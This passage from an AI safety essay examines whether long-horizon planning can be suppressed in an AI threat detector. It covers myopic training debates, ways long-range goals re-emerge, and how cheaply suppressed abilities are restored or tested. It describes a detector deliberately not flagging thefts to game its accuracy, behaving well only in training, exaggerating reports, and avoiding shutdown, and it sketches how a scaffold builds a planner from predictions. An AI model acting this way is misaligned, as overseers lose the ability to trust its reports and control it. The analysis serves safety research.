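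The two results conflict less than they seem to. A model could beat chance at completing a line by preparing only the last few words. Ma and Rui also found little long-range information in ordinary prose. Simple classifiers using the internal activity of three large models predicted the token eight places ahead no better than a guess based on how common each token is. The classifiers did far better on couplets, where the ending has to rhyme.

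These models probably don't have a general planning mechanism that a developer could find and delete. In Gemma-3-27B, Ma and Rui traced about 90% of the rhyme information passing through the line break to five attention heads. But Maar and colleagues found that the heads that mattered for planning rhymes in Gemma 2 did little for answering questions, so removing either model's rhyme heads would remove only one kind of planning.

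None of this is close to strategic planning, which involves many steps and other agents. The experiments also used models with at most 70 billion weights and studied only what they do without written reasoning. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that such planning might be limited partly because, in pretraining, a model that makes a poor choice still gets the correct word before its next prediction, so it never has to continue from its own mistakes. A model trained on its own outputs by reinforcement learning does have to continue from them, which may put it under more pressure to plan.

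If they are right, a detector that never had long-horizon reinforcement learning should look ahead less than one that did. Researchers could test this by training two copies of a model on the same tasks, one with ordinary rewards and one with MONA, and applying the rhyme and grammar tests to both. They would also need a test with an opponent, because a model could get much better at outwitting people without getting better at writing couplets.

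### The dispute over myopic training

AI safety researchers argued about myopia on internet forums before anyone ran such experiments. In 2020 Richard Ngo argued that myopic training was difficult and had no clear safety benefit. It requires developers to judge each action without waiting for its results, and it is much easier to judge a start-up idea after someone has tried it than before. AlphaGo's developers only had to recognise a win, but myopic training would have required them to know how good each move was, which nobody did.

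Ngo also showed that the difference between the two kinds of training is partly a matter of bookkeeping. Let M(s, a) be the score that a myopic overseer gives to action a in situation s. An ordinary system will end up valuing the actions in exactly the same way if its reward for moving from s to a new situation s′ is

R = M(s, a) − γ · max M(s′, a′)

where the maximum is over the actions available in s′. In the intruder example, suppose the overseer gives 1 point for reporting today, 2 for waiting and 3 for reporting the bigger attack tomorrow. With γ = 1, the matching ordinary rewards are 1 for reporting today, 2 − 3 = −1 for waiting and 3 for reporting tomorrow. Waiting is therefore worth −1 + 3 = 2 in total, the same as the overseer's score. If planning helps an ordinary system to earn those rewards, it should help a myopic system to predict those scores.

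Critics replied that this argument proves too much. The formula works for any scores, even random ones, and nobody expects a system trained on random scores to seek power. In their view, whether a system seeks power depends on where its scores come from. MONA's experiments partly support the critics, because the same rewards produced different behaviour when only the horizon changed. The results don't contradict the formula, which requires the rewards to change too.

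Rohin Shah, later the senior author of *MONA*, replied to Ngo that people make safer mistakes when they approve actions than when they define a long-run reward. A slightly wrong reward can make a disastrous strategy the highest-scoring one, while a person who had to approve every step would probably refuse at some point. But he agreed with Ngo that myopic training was not particularly likely to produce myopic cognition.

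They disagreed more about manipulation. Ngo described a system that writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to fill it with propaganda for AI. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer has to imagine the rest of the book, including the propaganda, which might persuade them. An overseer who can't imagine it in enough detail to be persuaded also can't supervise other detailed work, such as choosing the right bolts for a rocket months before assembly. A compromise is to wait for the outcome and then score each action separately. This makes the overseer's job easier but would also reward every step of a successful manipulation.

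Ngo's objections are weaker for an AI that detects threats than for one that writes novels or does engineering. An overseer labeling a file only has to decide whether it is evidence of a threat, not predict the results of a long project. For many archived cases, investigators already know the answer.

Evan Hubinger defended a different kind of myopia, in a system's goals. His example is a system whose only goal is to give the answer that a person would reach by consulting a vast number of copies of themselves. It could reason about events decades away, because that person would. But it would have no reason to deceive its developers, because its goal concerns only its current output, and nothing that happens later can help achieve it.

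Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that a design for a machine that must work for days contains long-range planning, whatever the designer's goal. He argued that a system that imitates a planner well enough to be useful will also imitate what makes the planner dangerous. Hubinger replied that developers should choose something safe to imitate, but conceded that the imagined person with many copies was probably not capable enough.

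Even if Hubinger is right, the guardian would still be a very good planner. Its goal would be unusually narrow, and the safety of the arrangement would depend on that goal staying narrow.

### How long-range goals could come back

Xu and Hubinger (2021), in *Open Problems with Myopia*, illustrate one way that short-sighted goals can lead to far-sighted behaviour. A system that presses a button gains 1 point in the current round and loses 10 in the next. If its goal is to maximise only its current-round score, it should press the button, unless it reasons that the system in the previous round was almost identical and must have made the same choice. By that reasoning, the current round is worth 1 − 10 = −9 if both press and 0 if neither does, so it should leave the button alone, as a far-sighted system would.

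Uncertainty can have the same effect. If pressing the button instead loses 10 points in every round after the thousandth, a system that doesn't know which round it is in should not press it if it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that it is past that point. Similarly, a detector that couldn't tell whether it was in training or in use might behave well in training for the sake of what it could do afterwards.

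Xu and Hubinger suggest building systems that never reason in these ways and so would, for example, always betray their own copies. They point out that existing theories of such agents don't rule out the agents rewriting themselves to become able to cooperate, which would help them do better.

A model could also get long-range goals in more ordinary ways. A language model imitating an ambitious person may take on that person's ambitions while the imitation lasts. Training may also favour simpler goals, and "catch as many thieves as possible" is simpler than the same goal with "before midnight" added. In the report *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that training a model to optimise for the long term can make goals that extend beyond the training episode more likely, even when the episodes are short. MONA's approval might have this effect, since it rewards a model for actions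 that will be useful later.

How likely training is to produce such behaviour depends on whether it compares choices within a round or systems across many rounds. In the button example, pressing scores one point more than not pressing in any given round, because the previous round is already over. But across many rounds, a system that never presses scores nine points more per round than one that always does.

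David Krueger and colleagues showed in 2020 that supposedly myopic training can end up using that second comparison. They used a similar game, in which cooperating lowers the reward now and raises it at the next step, so a learner with γ = 0 should never cooperate. They trained several learners side by side and regularly replaced the worst with copies of the best. Some learners then cooperated, because this selection favored good results over many steps. Learners trained with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from experience, sometimes cooperated even without selection.

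In a simulated recommendation service, the selected systems raised their scores partly by changing their audience. Krueger and colleagues use the term auto-induced distributional shift for cases like this, where a system changes its own future inputs. To remedy this, they repeatedly moved the learners between copies of the environment, so that the benefit of one learner's choice went to another.

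Developers can create the same incentive without noticing. If they run six versions of a detector for a month and keep the one with the best results, they select for anything that improves results over that month, even if they trained each version with γ = 0.

### A detector scored one verdict at a time

With separate scoring, the detector gains nothing in training by letting a small intrusion grow into a bigger one, winning its operators' trust to get wider access, or avoiding a shutdown that would reduce its future points. These behaviors are some of the main reasons to worry about a guardian that plans. Scientist AI relies on a similar separation between its answers and what happens after them.

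Training still rewards the detector for anything that improves its current verdict, including forecasting an intruder's next ten moves. If a person grades its reports, training also rewards it for being persuasive as well as right. Exaggerating the evidence in a report takes only one step, so myopic training won't prevent it. Developers could reduce this risk by scoring only the verdict and checking it against an answer fixed beforehand.

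The source of that answer matters. Suppose the detector raises an alarm, the security team locks the account and the theft never takes place. If developers label cases by whether a theft occurred, they will record this correct alarm as false, and training will discourage the detector from raising such alarms. Archived cases and staged attacks avoid the problem because the detector's verdict can't change what happened. A label that arrives years later also avoids it if nobody acted on the verdict in the meantime, but people who have such a system will usually want to act on its warnings.

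Retraining on new cases creates a feedback loop. Suppose the detector scans 10,000 files a day, analysts check the 100 it ranks as most suspicious, and the rest are recorded as harmless. On Monday there are ten thefts of a familiar kind and ten of a new kind. The top 100 files include nine of the familiar thefts and one of the new ones. When the detector retrains that night, nine of the ten new thefts are labeled harmless in its training data, so on Tuesday it ranks such thefts even lower.

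No planning is involved so far. But if developers then choose between versions of the detector by how well their verdicts match the records, they will tend to favour versions that produce records matching their own verdicts. A version that stopped flagging the new thefts early on would look very accurate. A detector that could plan, and had acquired the goal of scoring well in future, could stop flagging them deliberately. Developers could not tell these two detectors apart from a graph of their accuracy.

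Analysts could break much of the loop by also checking a random sample of the files that the detector had passed as harmless. Developers could exclude unchecked files from the training data and test new versions only on cases that no version had influenced. They could also use Krueger and colleagues' remedy and train one company's detector on another company's records. That would help only if the companies used different detectors, because a shared detector would still be training on the effects of its own decisions.

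## Can the suppressed ability be restored, and how would its absence be tested?

Suppressed planning would probably be easy to restore. Anyone who has a detector for planning already has what they need to restore it, and a user who can only ask the model questions could still build a planner around it. Tests can expose badly hidden planning, but a test that finds none mostly shows that the testers' data, methods and budget were not enough to bring it out.

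### Who might bring planning back

Fine-tuning requires the weights, suitable data and computing power. A detector's owner has the weights and probably runs them on chips that could also train them. The owner may also have a good reason to fine-tune the detector. If the engineer on call sleeps through an intruder alert, someone will propose training the detector to lock the account on its own, and later to pursue the intruder across servers.

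Someone who has stolen a model's weights, or downloaded published ones, can rent chips by the hour and fine-tune the model to try to restore planning. Examples of planning to train on are much easier to find than data on dangerous viruses. Some companies also let customers fine-tune a model without giving them the weights, but the company can then inspect the training data.

Planning could also come back by accident. An owner might fine-tune the detector to trace suspicious payments through several databases. In records of that work, someone chooses each query for what it will make possible later, so training on them gives the model practice at long-horizon agency. In the protein models of Maiwald and colleagues, even permitted data restored part of what the filter had removed.

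### What recovery has cost so far

Nobody has measured how much effort it would take to restore planning. The closest figures are for other abilities, and they come from different models with different definitions of success, so they give only a rough idea of the effort needed.

| Technique | Ability removed | What it took to restore it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering, language model | Knowledge of biological threats | Resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens; about $50 for one run | O'Brien and colleagues; cost from Maiwald and colleagues |
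| Data filtering, protein model | Prediction of viral proteins | 12 to 20 hours on one H100 chip, or $47 to $79 | Maiwald and colleagues |
| Gradient masking | Biology from Wikipedia | 350 steps | Shilov and colleagues |
| Safeguards added after pretraining | Knowledge of biological threats | Usually a few hundred steps | O'Brien and colleagues |
| Unlearning | Unrelated facts | Fine-tuning on some facts restored at least 88% of the original accuracy on others | Deeb and Roger |
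| Distillation into a fresh student | Simple arithmetic | About 2 million tokens | Lee and colleagues |
| Narrow training from scratch | Everything outside the task | No measurement; close to training a new network | |
| Myopic training | Possibly nothing | No measurement; the ability may still be there | |

A safeguard can beat its rivals and still be cheap to undo. Data filtering lasted more than ten times as long as the best alternative in *Deep Ignorance*, but the attack was tiny next to the original training:

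300 million ÷ 550 billion ≈ 0.00055, or about 0.05%

Training on a token takes about the same amount of computation in both cases, so the attack took roughly 1/1,800 of the computing power the developers had used. If the same fraction held for a model that cost $200 million to train, recovery would cost about $110,000. That might deter a hobbyist with a stolen copy, but not a government or the model's owner. Nobody has tested this on a model of that size, and the fraction could be quite different.

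### Seventy-eight examples of agency

The figures in the table are a poor guide to agency, which may need far less training. In *LIMI*, Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GLM-4.5, an open model with 355 billion weights from the Chinese company Zhipu, on only 78 examples. They collected 60 requests from working programmers and researchers and derived another 18 from changes to public software. Four doctoral students then worked through every request with GPT-5 as the agent, trying again until the job succeeded. The training examples were the full records of these jobs, including the agent's reasoning, tool use and recovery from mistakes.

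Each record averaged 42,400 tokens, so the whole set is about 3.3 million tokens, roughly a ninetieth of what O'Brien and colleagues used in their attacks. Fine-tuning on the set raised GLM-4.5's score on AgencyBench, a set of ten long projects, from 45.1% to 73.5%. A smaller version of the model went from 17.0% to 34.3%. The choice of records mattered a great deal. When Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned GLM-4.5 on 10,000 coding records from another dataset, it scored only 47.8%, and fine-tuning on 7,610 web-browsing records lowered its score to 36.7%.

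The model probably learned less than these results suggest. Xiao and colleagues' example request is a five-part project to build the board game Gomoku with increasingly strong computer opponents, and one of AgencyBench's ten tasks is almost the same. On other tests of coding and tool use, the average of the seven scores rose only from about 42% to 46%. When the model took those tests without the software tools it had practised with, the average rose from about 49% to 50%. Most of the gain seems to be in doing a certain kind of project with a certain set of tools.

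GLM-4.5 was also built for agentic work, so the 78 records improved an ability it already had. A few million tokens might likewise restore agency in a detector where it was only suppressed. LIMI is much weaker evidence that so little training would work on a detector that had never formed the ability. A useful follow-up would repeat the fine-tuning on a model of the same size that had never trained on agent records, but no one seems to have done this.

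### Knowing how and knowing when

Planning might return quickly even in a model without such training, if pretraining had already taught it the separate steps. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this idea for mathematics in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*. They compared nine base models, which had only been pretrained and had 0.5 to 32 billion weights, with the reasoning models that developers had made from them.

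The researchers first sorted the sentences in each reasoning model's written reasoning into 5 to 15 kinds, based on the internal activity behind them. These kinds were meant to capture steps such as checking a result, backtracking and setting a subgoal. For each kind, they trained a vector that made the base model take that step when added to the model's internal activity.

They then built a hybrid in which the base model writes the solution while the reasoning model processes the same text. Where the two models predict different next tokens, the program uses the reasoning model's activity to determine which kind of step should come next and adds the matching vector to the base model.

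For models trained purely by reinforcement learning, the hybrid closed about 76% of the gap between the base model and the reasoning model while steering only 5–12% of the tokens. If a base model solved 40% of problems and the reasoning model 80%, the hybrid would solve about 70%. A dozen vectors can't hold the solutions to all those problems, so the base model must already have been able to take most of the steps, and reinforcement learning mainly taught it when to take them.

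The hybrid did much worse for models that had learned by imitating another model's written reasoning, closing only 11% of the gap. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that imitation teaches a model new steps. Their title therefore fits only some reasoning models. The hybrid also relies on a fully trained reasoning model for its timing, so the experiment doesn't show how much training it would take to teach that timing to a model that lacked it.

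Size alone doesn't seem to give a model what reasoning training adds. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compares ordinary models with ones trained to reason at length. The three behaviours that this training amplified most were less common in the ordinary models at every size from 0.6 to 32 billion weights. So leaving out reasoning training does withhold something from a model, even if the model could learn it quickly.

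### Why planning might return faster than facts

Strategic planning may be easier to restore than missing facts. A model can't work out the date of a treaty by reasoning, so anyone who wants to restore such facts has to find them and put them in the training data. But a model that is good at detecting intruders can already predict what an intruder will do next and judge which outcome is worse. To plan, it may only need to learn to apply those abilities to its own actions. That could take very little training if reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has.

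The best evidence against this would be a capable model, trained on filtered data, that learned to plan as slowly as Lee and colleagues' fresh student learned Korean. Another piece of evidence would be the hybrid failing with a base model that had never been trained on worked solutions. The base models that Venhoff and colleagues used had presumably been trained on many, and so had learned the steps from what people had written. A good enough filter might have kept that material out.

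LIMI trained its model by imitation, so Venhoff and colleagues' result for imitation already causes some difficulty. If imitation has to teach new steps, 78 examples seem far too few to teach agency from nothing, and GLM-4.5's head start probably explains most of the gain. Neither experiment involved an opponent, and learning to outwit someone may take longer than learning to finish a software project.

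### A planner made out of questions

A user who can't change a model's weights can still write a program around the model. Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* quotes Holden Karnofsky's distinction between a "tool" and an "agent". A tool calculates which action would best achieve some aim and then shows people the result, while an agent does the same calculation and then carries out the action. By this standard, Google Maps is a tool that plans, and turning it into an agent requires only a car that follows its directions.

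A detector whose planning is suppressed would not do the first calculation, but a scaffolding program could assemble it from the detector's predictions. For example, the program could prompt the detector for five things a person might do next on a company network, then for what would follow from each, and repeat this until it had looked four steps ahead, which makes 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 780 situations. The program would then have the detector judge how suspicious each of the last 625 looked and how much data had been copied by then, and take the first step towards the best one. A detector should be good at making all of these judgments, and the program could get them without ever prompting it for a plan.

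Errors would build up. If each prediction is right nine times out of ten, all four predictions in a sequence are right only about 66% of the time. But the program can observe what happens after the first step and plan again from there, so it doesn't need a perfect four-step plan.

*End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) gives some idea of how much a scaffold can add. It tested a scaffold made up of a team of AI agents on four sets of problems from PlanBench, a planning benchmark. The scaffold raised GPT-5-mini's average success rate from 76.6% to 91.6%. With the stronger GPT-5.4, the scaffold solved every problem in three sets and over 90% in the fourth, while GPT-5.4 alone did much worse. It made almost no difference to Gemini 3 Flash, which already solved about 97%.

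All these models could plan to some extent without help, so the experiment doesn't show what a scaffold could do for a model that can't plan at all. The scaffold also writes problems in PDDL, a formal language that conventional planning software can read. That software is free and decades old, and a detector's owner could use it too.

### The pressure to let it act

Branwen's essay gives two reasons to expect that people will turn tools into agents. The first is economic. People are slow, which limits how fast any process that depends on them can run. If human review takes up half the time needed to make a trade, improving the trading program can at most double the speed of the process. If a detector finds an intruder in one second and a person takes ten minutes to respond, doubling the detector's speed saves only half a second.

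The second reason is that agents should be better at gathering information. A medical trial that can stop early or move patients to a more promising drug yields more information from the same number of patients. Likewise, a detector that can choose which server to examine next should find more than one that can only read the data it is given. The essay also gives a short proof. An agent can always choose not to act, so the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, provided it has had enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

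This argument applies to much more than strategic planning. The essay's list of useful "actions" includes paying attention to one part of an input and deciding how long to compute, neither of which requires a model to look beyond its current answer. A detector could therefore have many of an agent's advantages without long-horizon agency. It would still lack others, such as the ability to leave a suspicious company alone in March to see whom it calls in June.

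Some critics reply that tools and agents will specialise. Most of a model's knowledge comes from predicting fixed data, and an agent can be a fairly simple program that queries the predictor. People can read that program and inspect the plans that pass through it, which they can't easily do with a network's weights. This is a good reason to prefer such agents to ones trained end to end, but these critics also concede that a predictor and a simple program together make a planner.

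The economic argument is weaker for a guardian run by a treaty organisation than for a trading firm, because the guardian would have no customers to lose. According to the essay, regulation and fear of disaster might slow the spread of agents, but the pressure is likely to remain. It probably would, since the guardian would still have to compete with the attackers.

The blog post *Tools want to become agents* suggests that a tool's own advice might add to the pressure. If someone asks an AI for the best plan that uses only the owner's resources, the AI is itself one of those resources, and perhaps the most capable. The best plan could then be to use it as an agent. Nobody would ask a detector that only labels files for such a plan, but an operator might ask it why the last ten intruders got away, and the correct answer might be that it wasn't allowed to lock their accounts.

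### Planning benchmarks

The obvious way to test whether a model can plan is to ask it for a plan. A typical benchmark gives it a starting situation, a goal and a list of possible actions, then uses a program to check whether its plan works.

Models have improved quickly on these tests. Corrêa (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, used new problems based on the most recent International Planning Competition. GPT-3.5 solved none of the 360 problems, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 and the best conventional planning program solved 234. Gemini's score fell when Corrêa replaced all the meaningful words in the problems, but it still competed with the best programs.

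To show that suppression has worked, developers need to show that the model has become worse at planning but kept its other abilities. A low planning score alone isn't enough. In *PlanBench-XL* (2026), which tests planning with a very large set of software tools, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.06% and the small model Qwen3-8B scored zero, although nobody had tried to stop Qwen3-8B from planning.

*MindTopo* (2026) is a better template for this test because it scores reasoning and planning separately, on puzzles about how shapes and spaces connect. GPT-6 Astra averaged 59.54% on reasoning and 49.80% on planning, and every other model also did worse on planning. A detector with successfully suppressed planning should have a much wider gap, and its reasoning score should be as high as before. A small change in the gap would be weak evidence of suppression, because the gap already varies between ordinary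 models. Claude Haiku 5.5 did slightly better than GPT-5.5 on reasoning (19.87% against 18.58%) but worse on planning (5.40% against 8.00%).

Tests that count only finished tasks can miss planning ability that is partly intact. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) gives partial credit on long computer tasks, each limited to three hours. It found that even leading models struggled, but many made substantial progress on tasks they could not finish. A detector that completed four-fifths of a plan would score zero on a pass-or-fail test, yet a scaffold or a person might be able to supply the rest.

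Testers also have to make sure that a model isn't just recalling a published solution. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) makes this less likely by replacing names like "airplane_1" with random strings. Its fifty tasks have solutions of up to 63 actions, but they involve no uncertainty and no other agent, so a guardian's developers would need to add an opponent. They could have the detector try to move a file across a simulated network while another AI tries to stop it, then compare how well it does against a defender that adapts and one that follows fixed rules.

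### Time horizons as a yardstick

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures long-horizon agency by the length of the tasks a model can complete. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled people attempt each task, and its length is the average time taken by those who succeed. METR then runs the model several times on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve relating its chance of success to task length. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its predicted chance of success is 50%.

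METR found in 2025 that the horizon was doubling every few months. GPT-5, added to its results that August, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also reports that the abilities of public models are getting harder to measure. Developers could still use the horizon to measure suppression. Cutting it from 16 hours to two would mean halving it three times, and the result would still be about as good an agent as GPT-5.

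METR's definition of a long task is useful for testing detectors. It excludes searching ten million words for a few important ones, because many workers could split up the job, but includes debugging a complex system, because each repair reveals problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. A detector that can't plan should still do well at the search but fail at the debugging.

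The figures are rough. METR (2026) estimates that its choice of tasks often makes a horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. The pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculates that a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 but would hardly change the doubling time. These errors matter less when testers compare a model with a suppressed copy of itself, because both attempt the same tasks.

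A more serious objection is that the tasks are too tidy. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons extrapolated from METR's data with those OpenAI and Google measured on their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. For a safety test, overestimating a model's agency is better than underestimating it. But nobody knows how a model's horizon on software tasks relates to its horizon for deceiving people.

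Testers should also measure what the detector can do without written reasoning. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* does this for 43 benchmarks ("CoT" is chain of thought, or written reasoning). Without it, GPT-5.5 succeeded half the time on questions that take people about three minutes, and this time horizon for frontier models has doubled roughly every year since 2019. A person can decide within three minutes to hold back an alert until Friday, and if a detector could do the same without written reasoning, testers couldn't discover the decision by reading its notes.

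### Fine-tuning as a test

A model may fail a benchmark because it has learned to hide an ability, so testers also need to try to restore the ability. In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues tested this on "password-locked" models, which they trained to perform well when a prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations often restored the full ability without the password. Fine-tuning on one hidden skill could even restore others that had different passwords.

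Reinforcement learning often restored the suppressed ability too, without demonstrations, but the researchers warned that fine-tuning may be unreliable when good demonstrations aren't available. This is a problem for testing a superhuman detector, since nobody can demonstrate superhuman planning. Fine-tuning it on human plans could bring out human-level planning but leave any planning ability beyond that hidden. Reinforcement learning might go further, but it can only reward plans the model has tried.

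In 2025, researchers including some from Britain's AI Security Institute ran a game in which one team prepared five models, some of which hid what they could do, and another team tried to find out which. Training on a single correct demonstration restored the full performance of the models that were hiding it. But the same training sometimes improved the other models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been hiding anything.

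The same ambiguity would affect a test for planning, and testers couldn't use a frontier model that was never able to plan as a control, because none exists. They could instead train one group of small models with data about planning and another without it, suppress planning in the first group, and measure how quickly each group learns to plan.

Training on one kind of plan and testing on another would also help. If a few hours of training on board games made a detector better at designing procurement fraud, it probably already had a general ability to plan. The testers should spend at least as much as a plausible attacker would, which might be under $100 for a small model but over $100,000 for a large one. They should also let another AI write and revise the prompts, since the Microsoft study recovered many supposedly forgotten facts this way.

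### Looking for plans inside the network

Internal probes could find planning that never appears in a model's output. They worked well on the Sokoban network because the researchers knew that a plan for pushing boxes would include a direction for each square. No one knows what a plan to mislead an auditor would look like inside a model, so a probe that finds nothing may have been trained to find the wrong thing.

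A positive result from a probe could also mislead, because a good detector has to represent future steps to predict what an intruder will do. If testers find a future theft represented in the detector's internal activity, it may be only a forecast. To check, they would have to change that activity and observe what happens. If the detector then predicts a different theft, the activity was a forecast. If it starts to delay its alerts or leave things out of its reports, the activity may have been part of the detector's own plan.

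### When the tests find nothing

If a detector fails all 300 planning tasks in a test, testers can be fairly confident that its true success rate is below 1%, because a detector with a 1% rate would have only about a 5% chance of failing them all (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049). But if it handles 10,000 cases a day, a rate just under 1% would still allow almost a hundred successful plans a day. The 1% bound also applies only to tasks like the ones in the test, and only if the detector performed as well as it could.

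Failing to restore planning by fine-tuning supports only the conclusion that recovery takes more resources than the testers used, given the methods they knew about. That conclusion can become outdated. Xiao and colleagues got much better results from training on 78 records than on 10,000 others, so finding a better set of examples could suddenly reduce the resources needed for recovery by a large amount, without any new computing power.

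Test results apply only to the weights that were tested, and the owner's next update will change them. A careful owner would apply each update to a copy first and repeat the tests, including the attempt to restore the ability by fine-tuning. For a large model, this might add $100,000 to the cost of a routine update, and an owner rushing to stop a new kind of attack would be tempted to skip it.
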